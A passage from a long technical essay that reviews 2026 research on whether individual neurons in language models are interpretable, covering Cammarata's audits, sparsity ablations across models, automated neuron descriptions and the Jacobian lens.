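For language models, Cammarata relies on what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of its poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

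He compares these numbers with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that he and his colleagues at OpenAI counted as interpretable in 2023. The increase is large, but the two figures measure different things. The OpenAI figure depended on how well a written explanation predicted a neuron's activation, and a pole can have one main function even if nobody has written a description that predicts it well. Some of the increase must come from the change of measure, and some from newer models and better tools.

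Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the score. If a neuron fires positively on legal contracts and negatively on recipes, it counts as one neuron with two unrelated jobs, but as two clean poles. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then only 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) have one main job at each pole, and many of those have two jobs in all. Counting poles is reasonable for a gated language model, which can use the two signs separately, but this reasoning does not apply to InceptionV1, which discards negative values.

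The unexplained percentage is small, but it can still amount to many poles. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model in the same series, has 884,736 poles. If the same percentages applied to it, about 18,000 to 35,000 would remain unexplained. Those poles could matter a great deal to anyone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on where he draws the line for weak activations. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people associated with Trump. Another neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He thinks that including weak activations mostly adds related things and seldom makes a legible neuron illegible. Counting only strong activations, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97 per cent in the sets he has examined more closely, though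 he notes that these samples are small.

Weak activations can matter because there are so many of them. A neuron might fire on 1,000 tokens, 50 of them about the Titanic at strength 10 and the other 950 about assorted subjects at strength 1. The strongest 5 per cent of its activations would all be about the Titanic, but the Titanic would account for only 500 of its total activation of 1,450, or about a third. Whether this neuron has one main job depends on whether the weak activations affect the model's output, which can't be determined from a list of passages. Cammarata prefers to trust the range of activations that each neuron learns, and is wary of imposing one standard on all neurons. This may suit the study of individual neurons, but it makes an overall percentage harder for others to reproduce.

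Whether a neuron does one job also depends on what counts as one job. *Polysemanticity is a misnomer*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a culture with separate concepts for pedestrian gates and vehicle gates, whose members would think the English word "gate" had two meanings. The writer explored neurons in GPT-2 XL and found hardly any with truly unrelated meanings. Many stood for an abstract concept that took different forms in text, such as the closing remarks of a sales email. Cammarata has the same difficulty with closely related idioms in two languages, since people might disagree about whether to count them as one thing or two.

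Researchers studying neurons in language models can therefore reach opposite conclusions. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) calls polysemanticity "widespread" and proposes a system of several AI agents to explain neurons with more than one concept. Liu, Miao and colleagues could count a neuron with one main job and three offshoots as polysemantic, while Cammarata could count it as clean.

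A neuron's effect on the model's output can sometimes show whether apparently unrelated activations are connected. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", a connection Cammarata's tool missed because it used only the text leading up to each activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined outputs systematically and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

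### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one concept and, during training, extends to related concepts and from those to others. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". Later it also responded to "diy", which contains those letters, and later still to "do it yourself", which has the same meaning as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it polysemantic, because "iy" and "do it yourself" are not related by spelling or meaning.

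He traces the idea to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper he worked on, although he had not yet watched neurons grow during training. More recently, he retrained InceptionV1 with its original, faulty architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find. He says they had spread too widely, but into neighbouring concepts.

If he is right, a mixed neuron is much less of an obstacle. A researcher who knows how a neuron grew may be able to guess branches that nobody has seen, whereas knowing some members of an arbitrary mixture doesn't help to predict the others. But recursive generalization does not make the neuron's description shorter. To predict when the finished neuron fires, one still has to list "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself".

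The greater danger is that a determined observer can connect almost anything. Leiphone illustrates recursive generalization with a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and extends to yellow things in general, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and finally broccoli. Each step is reasonable, but a few steps linked by colour, shape or setting will reach most of the visible world, and an account that could fit any combination of inputs would not explain any of them.

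A comparison with chance would show how serious this problem is. Judges could look at pairs of concepts that share a neuron, mixed with random pairs from different neurons, without knowing which were which. If they found a plausible link in 70 per cent of the random pairs, finding one in 90 per cent of the real pairs would be a modest result. In a harder test, judges would see a neuron partway through training and predict its next branch. People are good at inventing a connection once they know both concepts, but a correct prediction would mean that the neuron's growth follows some rule.

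### Growth or packing

Recursive generalization and superposition both allow a neuron to end up with several meanings, so listing those meanings can't show which explanation is right. The order in which the meanings appear is more informative, but it isn't enough on its own, since overlapping features could also arrive one at a time under superposition, perhaps with the most common first. In Cammarata's account, each new meaning arises from one the neuron already has. Finding that each new meaning is closer to the neuron's existing meanings than to those of other neurons at the same point in training would favour his account.

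Even finding that the things in a neuron are related would not rule out superposition, though it would count against arbitrary groupings. Cammarata describes superposition as putting things together simply because they don't interfere, which makes the groupings almost meaningless. That description fits the toy models in which features occur independently. But the network that Prieto and colleagues trained on real text kept related words together, so superposition can group related features too.

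To test for packing directly, researchers have to look for neurons like the later one in the car-and-dog example, which recovers a feature from a combination of neurons that each mean something else. Finding many of them would support the older view, even if every individual neuron had a sensible label. Failing to find them after a thorough search would be much better evidence for Cammarata's view than any percentage of neurons with sensible labels.

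InceptionV1 itself provides some evidence for the older view. *Curve Detectors*, a 2020 article by Cammarata and colleagues, described a family of neurons that respond to curves at different angles. The article argued that these neurons had no meaningful second function, that their weak responses to edges and angles were a natural extension of the main one, and that together they covered every orientation. In 2024, researchers applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that were missing from this family and did not correspond to any single neuron. They also found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable contributed to interpretable features.

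Angles are continuous, so there is always room for another curve detector between two existing ones. If one neuron prefers curves at 0° and another prefers curves at 45°, a curve at 22° will activate both to some degree, and an autoencoder may record that combination as a separate feature. This could explain the missing curve detectors without requiring any features to be hidden in the network, and the original neurons would remain fully interpretable. The number of features an autoencoder finds also depends partly on the size of its dictionary, as the base64 example showed, so some of the new detectors may simply be finer divisions of the same range of angles.

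This explanation works less well for the neurons that had seemed uninterpretable. If they make sense only as contributors to features spread over several neurons, then studying neurons one at a time misses real structure, even in the network that Cammarata knows best. He might answer that better tools would make those neurons interpretable on their own, as he says happened with the cat-and-car neuron. Leiphone also reports that he found the autoencoders' features responded to a range of things several times broader than the original neurons did, though a tool for separating mixed concepts should produce narrower features. Researchers could settle the matter by changing the activity of a newly found curve feature, while holding the familiar curve neurons steady, and checking whether later layers respond.

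### Christopher Potts's objection

Christopher Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems any easier. MIT Technology Review reported his remark, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of its coverage.

"Hunch" is too dismissive of the work on image models, because Cammarata retrained a network under controlled conditions and put it online for anyone to browse, and other researchers can repeat the ablations on the car circuit. The word is fairer for the language models, because his main figure comes from audits he calls preliminary and depends on his own judgement of what counts as one job. The evidence for recursive generalization falls in between. He has watched particular neurons grow this way, but good examples can't show how often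 it happens.

Potts also argues that even if every premise of the essay were true, researchers would avoid training a second model and the errors it introduces, but they would still have to explain how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also doubt that the essay changes the overall picture much. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, adds that larger models need more neurons per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged.

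Cammarata concedes part of this. Responding to the essay's reception, he said that some people had taken his claims too far, that the good news had limits and was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. He also promised technical results on modern language models, which Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published on 10 November.

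## Tests of whether neurons in language models are sparse, describable and predictable

Tigges and colleagues relied more on measurement than Cammarata did in his audits, and worked with a single model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They reasoned that neurons would be the wrong units to study if most played no identifiable role in the computation, if each fired strongly on inputs too varied for a short description to cover, or if descriptions were too loose to predict when and how strongly a neuron fires. They concluded that neurons generally have none of these faults, although some really are polysemantic.

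### Experts and the router

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of a single large one. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, describes how a learned router selects a few experts for each token and the layer combines their outputs, giving each a weight. If the router selects two experts, the layer adds

g₁ × expert₁(x) + g₂ × expert₂(x)

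to the residual stream, where g₁ and g₂ are the weights. The other experts do nothing for that token, so developers can give a model many more parameters without a matching rise in computation. The name of the Qwen model includes both sizes: 35 billion parameters in all, of which about 3 billion are active on any one token.

In each layer, the selected experts have 4,096 neurons in total. A shared expert also processes every token, whichever experts the router selects.

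### Switching off weak activations

For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in each layer and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. They did not change the shared expert. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss started at 2, a rise of 2.9 per cent would take it to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) would fall from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent. On average, the weak activations therefore contribute little to the model's predictions. But the strongest 320 neurons change from one token to the next, so this doesn't mean that 92 per cent of the neurons could be removed permanently.

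A small rise in average loss can also come from large errors on a few tokens. The loss would rise by the same amount if predictions for 99 of every 100 tokens were unaffected and the model gave the correct token about 1/330 of its former probability in the remaining case. One such error during a long calculation could make the answer wrong, so a model could lose much of its ability to reason while its average loss hardly changed.

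Tigges and colleagues consider "double-negative" activations as a way of restoring reasoning. These are the positive activations that a gated neuron produces when both of its factors, SiLU(gate · x) and up · x, are negative. They are usually small, because SiLU never falls below about −0.28. If up · x is −2, the activation can't exceed 0.56, whereas gate · x = 3 and up · x = 2 give 5.7. A rule that keeps only the largest activations will therefore tend to remove double-negative ones. The neuron for "again" that Gerstner and Schütze studied showed its recognisable behaviour when both factors were negative. If such activations contribute to reasoning, an activation's size is an imperfect measure of its importance.

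For most purposes, a neuron's strongest activations still seem to be a good guide to what it does. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. These percentiles compare one neuron's activations across many tokens, whereas the ablation compared many neurons on one token. Both results suggest that explaining a neuron's strongest activations explains most of its contribution. This partly answers the worry about neurons that have a few strong activations on one subject and many weak ones on others.

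However, sparsity is not evidence against superposition. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features overlapped most when they were rarely active. A neuron that fires strongly on 3 per cent of tokens could still be responding to an arbitrary mixture of Korean text and academic citations. Sparsity leaves fewer activations to explain without making any of them easier to explain.

### The same measurement on 23 models

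inneratom-ai repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that they had ordinary MLP layers with no router, and six were mixtures of experts. The replication fixed the rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token rose about twentyfold. The number rose in the other families too:

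| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the rise may come from the way the test sets its limit. A larger model usually has a lower loss, so 2.9 per cent of it is a smaller amount. Under the test, a loss of 3 can rise by 0.087, but a loss of 2 can rise by only 0.058. The larger model also makes better predictions, which unsurprisingly take more neurons. But nobody could read 286,000 neurons to understand one prediction, however clear each neuron was. The rising number of neurons is a better measure of the work of explaining a model than the falling share, which makes large models look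 increasingly easy to understand.

The replication also changes the figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues left every neuron in the shared expert on, and counting those neurons raises the share kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8 per cent of active neurons to about 18 per cent. (This implies that the shared expert has about 500 neurons, which would mean keeping 820 out of 4,596.) The share is lower if the shared expert is pruned too. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed only 12 per cent of them, or roughly 550 per layer, to stay within the same limit. That is still sparse, but less so than the headline figure of 7.8 per cent.

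A separate problem is that the router may make neurons look more selective than they are. In a dense model, a neuron that fires at random would have its strongest activations on unrelated words. If the same neuron belonged to an expert that receives only numbers, it would activate only on numbers and look like a number detector, even though the router had done the sorting.

inneratom-ai found signs of this. Neurons in experts looked unusually selective, in that their strongest activations landed on few distinct tokens, but only when the researchers measured them on the tokens the router sent. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai then sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard method that puts similar items into groups, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of the apparent clarity in those models comes from sorting tokens into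 groups.

This matters less to someone who only wants to predict the model. If an expert receives only numbers, "fires on numbers" accurately describes its neurons, whatever the reason. It matters more for the claim that neurons are naturally clean, since dense models have no router to sort tokens. Goodfire's model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, may also behave differently from the two that inneratom-ai checked, because its choice of expert depends much less on the incoming token. inneratom-ai has yet to run the k-means check on it. Cammarata says that dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly similar in his audits, which would suggest that the router plays only a small part. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90 per cent figure, which the sparsity measurements do not address.

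### Small circuits in a model without a router

The research organisation Transluce had already found evidence of sparsity in a dense model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a model needs to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. For example, the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The parents", and to "have" than to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

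To find the neurons responsible, they compared each sentence with a version in which the subject had changed from singular to plural or the reverse. Each neuron's score was

(activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × effect per unit of activation

where the effect is on the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs. A neuron that outputs 3 after "The parents" and 1 after "The parent", and adds 0.2 to the gap for each unit of activation, gets a score of 0.4. Estimating the effect per unit is the hard part, because a neuron's output passes through many nonlinear steps before it reaches the end of the model. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of those steps fixed at the values they have on that input, so that the remaining calculation is linear.

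They then kept the neurons with the highest scores, set all the others to their average activation and ran the original model. To judge the result, they used a measure called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with nothing) / (gap with the whole model − gap with nothing)

"Nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average. If the gap is 5 in the whole model, 1 with nothing and 4.8 with the circuit, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.95. Another measure, completeness, applies the same formula to the model with the circuit removed. The result should be close to zero. Otherwise, the rest of the model can do the task without the circuit.

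About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. They did as well as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, which researchers had assumed would be much smaller than neuron circuits. Part of the case against neurons came from earlier comparisons that tested autoencoder features against the MLP layer's outputs rather than its neurons' activations. Each output combines contributions from all the layer's neurons and is a coordinate of the residual stream, with no nonlinear function of its own. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

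The 200 neurons are hard to compare with the hundreds of thousands that inneratom-ai counted. Arora and colleagues needed to preserve only a choice between two verbs in short template sentences, while inneratom-ai needed to preserve the model's predictions in general. The average activations also already contained whatever the template sentences had in common. A researcher with a narrow question may need only a few hundred neurons, even in a model that uses far more on every token.

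A circuit also includes the connections between neurons, and these were less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80 per cent.

They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where it has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method picked out 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. They then multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen factor. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, and scaling five of the six groups changed its top answer. In a set of 50 similar questions, adjusting one pole of a single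 neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons do what their labels suggest. But the researchers picked them partly because their labels made sense, and the other 234 may be harder to understand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

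### Sorting a neuron's activations into modes

Tigges and colleagues used similar attribution tools to study what individual neurons do. Readers can disagree about whether the passages that activate a neuron share one concept, so the team first traced the neuron's connections. For a given firing, they identified which earlier neurons drove it and which later components used its output. These connections form a subcircuit. The team then grouped firings with similar subcircuits and called each group a mode.

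One neuron in the study has to do with Colorado but also has a rare tornado mode. As an invented illustration of how its firings could be grouped, suppose it fires on ski reports, football results and storm warnings. On the first two, the same place-name neurons might drive it, and later neurons might use its output to make "Denver" more likely. These firings would belong to one mode, even though skiing and football are different subjects. On storm warnings, weather neurons might drive it instead, and its output might help to predict "touched down", so these firings would belong to a second mode.

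Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, and the rest had only a few important modes. This result supports Cammarata's view better than his own audits do, because it depends less on whether an observer can think of a link between two subjects. A neuron whose activations seem unrelated may do one job for the network.

The clustering still requires judgement. No two firings have exactly the same subcircuit, so the researchers have to decide how similar two must be to count as one mode. A looser standard gives fewer modes, much as a smaller dictionary gives a sparse autoencoder fewer features.

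As a baseline, Tigges and colleagues run the same procedure on random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons. If a random direction also seemed to have only one or two modes, the low count for neurons would be a product of the method. Automated interpreters can find plausible meanings even in networks with random weights. But random directions are a weak baseline, because each one mixes the activations of many neurons and so ought to have many modes even if neurons are only moderately clean. Comparing neurons with the features of a good sparse autoencoder would be a better test of whether neurons are the best units to study.

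A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron with several modes adds the same vector to the stream for Colorado as for a tornado, apart from the size and sign. Later layers can distinguish the two only by using other information in the stream. Tigges and colleagues traced two circuits to study how the model does this. For these neurons at least, a full explanation has to include other neurons as well as an accurate list of modes.

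Rare modes are also easy to overlook. A mode that occurs once in ten million tokens would hardly affect an average, and the neuron would still count as having one dominant mode, even if the rare one mattered for safety.

### Descriptions in plain language

A description of a neuron is useful if it lets a reader predict what the neuron will do. Transluce's *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covered all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. The paper gives the cost as about 4.6 US cents per neuron, which comes to about $21,000 for the whole model.

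Their method built on OpenAI's from 2023, but they had a language model suggest 25 descriptions of each neuron, based on 10 to 20 of the passages that activated it most strongly. They kept the description that best predicted the neuron's activations on new passages. This selection made a large difference. For one neuron in the last layer, the suggestion "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB" scored 0.86. The best score rose steadily as the researchers sampled more suggestions, so a low score may only mean that they sampled too few.

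The winning descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a subset of the neurons. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 is perfect, so 0.61 accounts for about 37 per cent of the variance. The test used the 20 passages that activated a neuron most and only five random ones, which gave more weight to strong activations. Choi and colleagues note that some of the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations, which their descriptions might not cover.

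Tigges and colleagues had research agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it. They then gave each description to a judge model and tested it in several ways.

In the detection test, the judge could tell text that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. A completely wrong description would not do so well, but one that is too broad might, because random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires only on Denver's sports teams, a judge given the description "fires on Colorado" could still tell its passages from almost any random ones. Adding passages about Colorado's mountains or politics to the test would show that the description is too broad.

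The accuracy also looks less impressive for neurons that seldom fire. Suppose the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time, whether or not the neuron fires, and the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000. Among a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 of the 1,000 in which the neuron fires. It would also wrongly flag 49,950 others, so fewer than 2 per cent of its predictions that the neuron will fire would be right. The test shows that descriptions identify roughly the right subject, but a high score doesn't mean they can be used to predict reliably when a rarely firing neuron will fire.

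The simulation test was more demanding. The judge used a neuron's description to predict its activation token by token where the neuron fires strongly, and these simulated values replaced the real ones. Ablating a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and the simulated values undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone.

Suppose that ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and that at most 0.008 of this is restorable. A simulation that recovers 73 per cent of the restorable damage then reduces the loss by about 0.0058, which is 58 per cent of the total damage. How much of the whole effect a description captures therefore also depends on how much of the damage is restorable.

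Still, recovered damage is a better measure than the correlation that Choi and colleagues used. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions that were always half the true value would get a perfect score, even though they could affect the model quite differently. It also counts errors that don't change the model's output as heavily as errors that do. Recovered damage avoids both problems because it measures how the predictions affect the model. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if simulations replaced thousands of neurons at once, since small errors in one layer could then feed into the next.

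The third test produced the most striking result. The judge used the descriptions to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A vague description might pass the detection test, but it would be little help in writing text that beats everything in the corpus, so the descriptions must have captured something that drives the neurons.

The synthesis test is good at showing that a description is right about one cause of a neuron's firing, but it can't show that there are no others. A writer who knew only that the Colorado neuron responds to Colorado could set an activation record with text full of Colorado place names, without discovering that it also responds to tornadoes. Text written to excite a neuron may also be unlike anything the model normally reads. The detection test can pick up missing causes, since passages about tornadoes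 would count against a description that mentioned only Colorado. But if those passages are rare, few will appear in the sample.

Tigges and colleagues see the same pattern in all their results. The more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. The tests are more convincing together than separately, because descriptions that work only for strong activations would be of limited use if weak ones mattered as much, and the ablation suggests that weak ones matter less on average. The exceptions would be tasks, perhaps including some kinds of reasoning, that depend on weak activations.

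### The choice of test texts

All these scores depend on the texts researchers use. A neuron can seem to have a single meaning because the sample leaves out its other uses. Shone and Dunlap list this among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons, citing a 2021 study in which explanations changed with the dataset. Choi and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by combining a million chatbot conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text, since either source alone could miss some of what a chat model does.

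testingthewaters, who admired Goodfire's study, made this the main objection to it. If the aim is to anticipate new behaviour, an explanation that works on ordinary text has passed only the easier part of the test. The post asks what Goodfire's dataset contained and proposes five kinds of input to try.

Some of these inputs would test whether descriptions of neurons still work when a text has little familiar meaning. One is a series of observations from a random process with hidden states, invented for the test. The model would have to learn the pattern from the prompt to predict the next observation, and a neuron's usual association with, say, Colorado might have little to do with how it contributes to that prediction. Another is gibberish made of random words or phrases. A third is the glitch token, a token or sequence that causes strange behaviour in a model for no obvious reason.

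The other two are closer to how people use and misuse chatbots. System prompts and the documents that developers write to shape a model's character may be emphasized late in training, so neurons could respond to them in ways that web text would not reveal. A wrong prediction could do the most harm on jailbreaks and other malicious prompts.

The synthesis test partly answers the objection, since the descriptions still worked on passages that were not in the corpus. But the judge wrote those passages to fit the descriptions. Jailbreaks and gibberish would be a harder test, because nobody would have chosen them to fit what researchers already believed about a neuron.

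The sparsity result needs the same check. A model might need only 320 neurons per layer to continue an ordinary web page and many more to follow a rule it has just learned from the prompt. Measuring the rise in loss separately for each kind of text would be simple and would show whether the rise on unfamiliar tasks is much larger than the 2.9 per cent average.

testingthewaters also suggests comparing an explanation with what one could predict by reading the prompt alone. If a prompt asks about skiing near Denver, anyone could guess that a Colorado neuron will fire and that the answer will mention mountains. A description of the neuron would be more valuable if it helped someone predict an answer that the prompt gave no reason to expect.

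## Reading a neuron by what it adds to the output

Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions mainly by how well they predict when a neuron fires. In a two-part study from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap start instead from what a neuron adds to the model's output. Since a neuron can only add or subtract one fixed vector, its effect may be simple even if the passages that activate it seem to have nothing in common. Shone and Dunlap interpret these vectors, then test the interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

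### From an output vector to a list of words

An output vector is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers. To interpret it, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic's interpretability team introduced earlier in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates which words a vector makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

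An older tool, the logit lens, multiplies the vector directly by the unembedding matrix, the grid of weights that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. This ignores the layers in between, which may react to the vector by adding other things to the stream. The J-lens allows for those reactions:

1. At a given layer, calculate how a tiny change to each number in the residual stream would change each number in the final stream, at the same token and at every later one. This table of rates of change is a Jacobian.
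2. Average the tables over many token positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble training text. This leaves one table per layer.
3. Multiply the vector by its layer's table, which estimates the vector's usual effect on the final stream.
4. Apply the model's own final rescaling and unembedding matrix, and sort the tokens by score.

With h for the residual stream, ℓ for the layer, and t and t′ for the earlier and later token positions, the table and the readout for a vector v are

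J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts and positions with t′ ≥ t

lens(v) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ v))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, without changing their order.

As an invented example, take a stream of two numbers and a neuron whose output vector is (0, 1). The unembedding matrix scores "boat" with the weights (2, 0), "river" with (1, 1) and "table" with (−1, 1). In later layers, adding 1 to the second number usually raises the first number of the final stream by 1 and lowers the second by 0.5. The J-lens therefore converts (0, 1) into (1, −0.5) before scoring the words. Leaving out the rescaling, the scores are:

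| | boat | river | table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| J-lens | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The logit lens misses "boat", the word this neuron promotes most. If the neuron's activation is negative, the signs reverse and "table" comes first.

Averaging over prompts shows a vector's general effect, but that average can be misleading about a particular context. If a vector raises the score of "boat" by 1 in nine contexts and lowers it by 4 in a tenth, the average is +0.5, and "boat" may appear in the readout. Switching the neuron off in the tenth context would show that it lowers the score there, which is why the readouts need experiments to back them up.

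The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, and it misses most of a model's features. Its readouts are also noisy in roughly the first third of a model's layers. If that holds for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lens is little help with about 150,000 of that model's neurons.

Some of the noise comes from the lens itself, so a neuron's list of words may look meaningless because of the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that certain token positions corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readouts. It more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

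### The "John" neuron

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the output both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description, which Choi and colleagues' method generated from text that activates the neuron, does not mention John.

The neuron's sign makes it easier to misread. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds the negative of its output vector. A researcher who applied the lens to the output vector itself would get a list of words that the neuron makes less likely.

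Whether this neuron is polysemantic depends on the definition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines the term by what makes a neuron fire. By that standard the neuron looks polysemantic, because it fires on two unrelated subjects, password cracking and the Gospels. Judged by its output, though, it does the same thing in both cases, making "John" more likely.

The two views become more similar if a description of what activates a neuron can refer to the word the model is about to produce. For example, "fires when the next word is likely to be John" is short and covers both prompts. Replacing "John" with "boat" gives a description that fits the stray activations of Cammarata's Titanic neuron.

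However, the J-lens describes vectors with tokens, and one token can have several meanings. A neuron that added "bank" for both rivers and money would also seem to have a single function, though most people would say it represented two concepts. The program and the Gospel author share little besides a name. I would call the neuron legible, because "adds John" describes its effect accurately, but I wouldn't say it represents a single concept in the ordinary sense. Two prompts also can't show how general the rule is. A fuller test would use many questions whose answer is some other John, along with questions about password cracking and the Gospels whose answer isn't John.

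### Two unrelated concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They use this to answer the objection that many neurons fire on unrelated inputs.

If a neuron's output vector promoted both "Seoul" and "footnote", then every time it fired in a passage about Korea, it would also push the model towards footnotes, and other components would have to cancel the unwanted part. The "John" neuron doesn't cause this problem. A neuron that promotes one concept when it fires positively and a different one when it fires negatively doesn't either, because it can't do both at once.

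Some theories of superposition predict a lot of this mixing. If a language model worked throughout like the construction by Hänni and colleagues, most neurons would contribute to many unrelated results whenever they fired. The low rate of mixing is better evidence against this than a list of neurons with sensible labels, because it reflects how neurons affect the rest of the network.

The rate still depends on what the lens can detect. If a vector's second contribution encodes grammar or position and corresponds to no particular word, it may not appear in the readout. Someone also has to decide which concepts are unrelated and how far down the list of words to look, since a strong push towards "Seoul" could hide a weaker one towards "footnote".

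A low rate can also leave many mixed contributions in a single prediction. The largest Granite model that inneratom-ai tested needed about 170,000 neurons per token. If 1 per cent of their contributions were mixed, 1,700 would be mixed for each token. Many might be too small to matter, but a rate per case does not measure how much of the model's behaviour depends on them.

### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

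Earlier studies suggested that models represent the same concept differently from layer to layer. If so, a vector that means "boat" in layer 10 might mean nothing in layer 20. Researchers would need a separate dictionary for each layer and would struggle to recognise neurons in different layers that do the same job.

Shone and Dunlap tested whether layers use the same coordinates by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. For example, they might take the vector a neuron normally adds to the stream in layer 10 and add it in layer 20 instead. If the layers used different coordinates, the vector's effect would disappear or change. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

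This fits the design of the residual stream, in which a vector from layer 10 is still present in layer 20 unless a layer in between has cancelled it. A shared set of coordinates lets later layers use earlier results without translating them first.

The result seems to conflict with the reason for the J-lens, which uses a different table for each layer because representations change on the way to the output. The two could be compatible if a vector's meaning is separate from the steps that turn it into words. A vector for "Texas" could mean the same thing in layers 10 and 20 even if the model still needed layers 21 to 25 to get from "Texas" to "Austin". Moving the vector from layer 10 to layer 20 would then preserve its effect, but moving it to layer 30 would put it past the layers it needs. If so, the meaning should hold over most layers and fail near the end. In the paper that introduced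 the J-lens, readouts in the final layers also change from abstract concepts to the word the model is about to produce.

A vector can have roughly the same meaning in two layers but a weaker effect in one of them. If the stream has length 10 in one layer and 50 in another, a vector of length 1 is a tenth as long as the stream in the first and a fiftieth as long in the second. A fair comparison has to distinguish a vector whose meaning has changed from one that has become too small relative to the stream to matter.

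### Facts with many contributors

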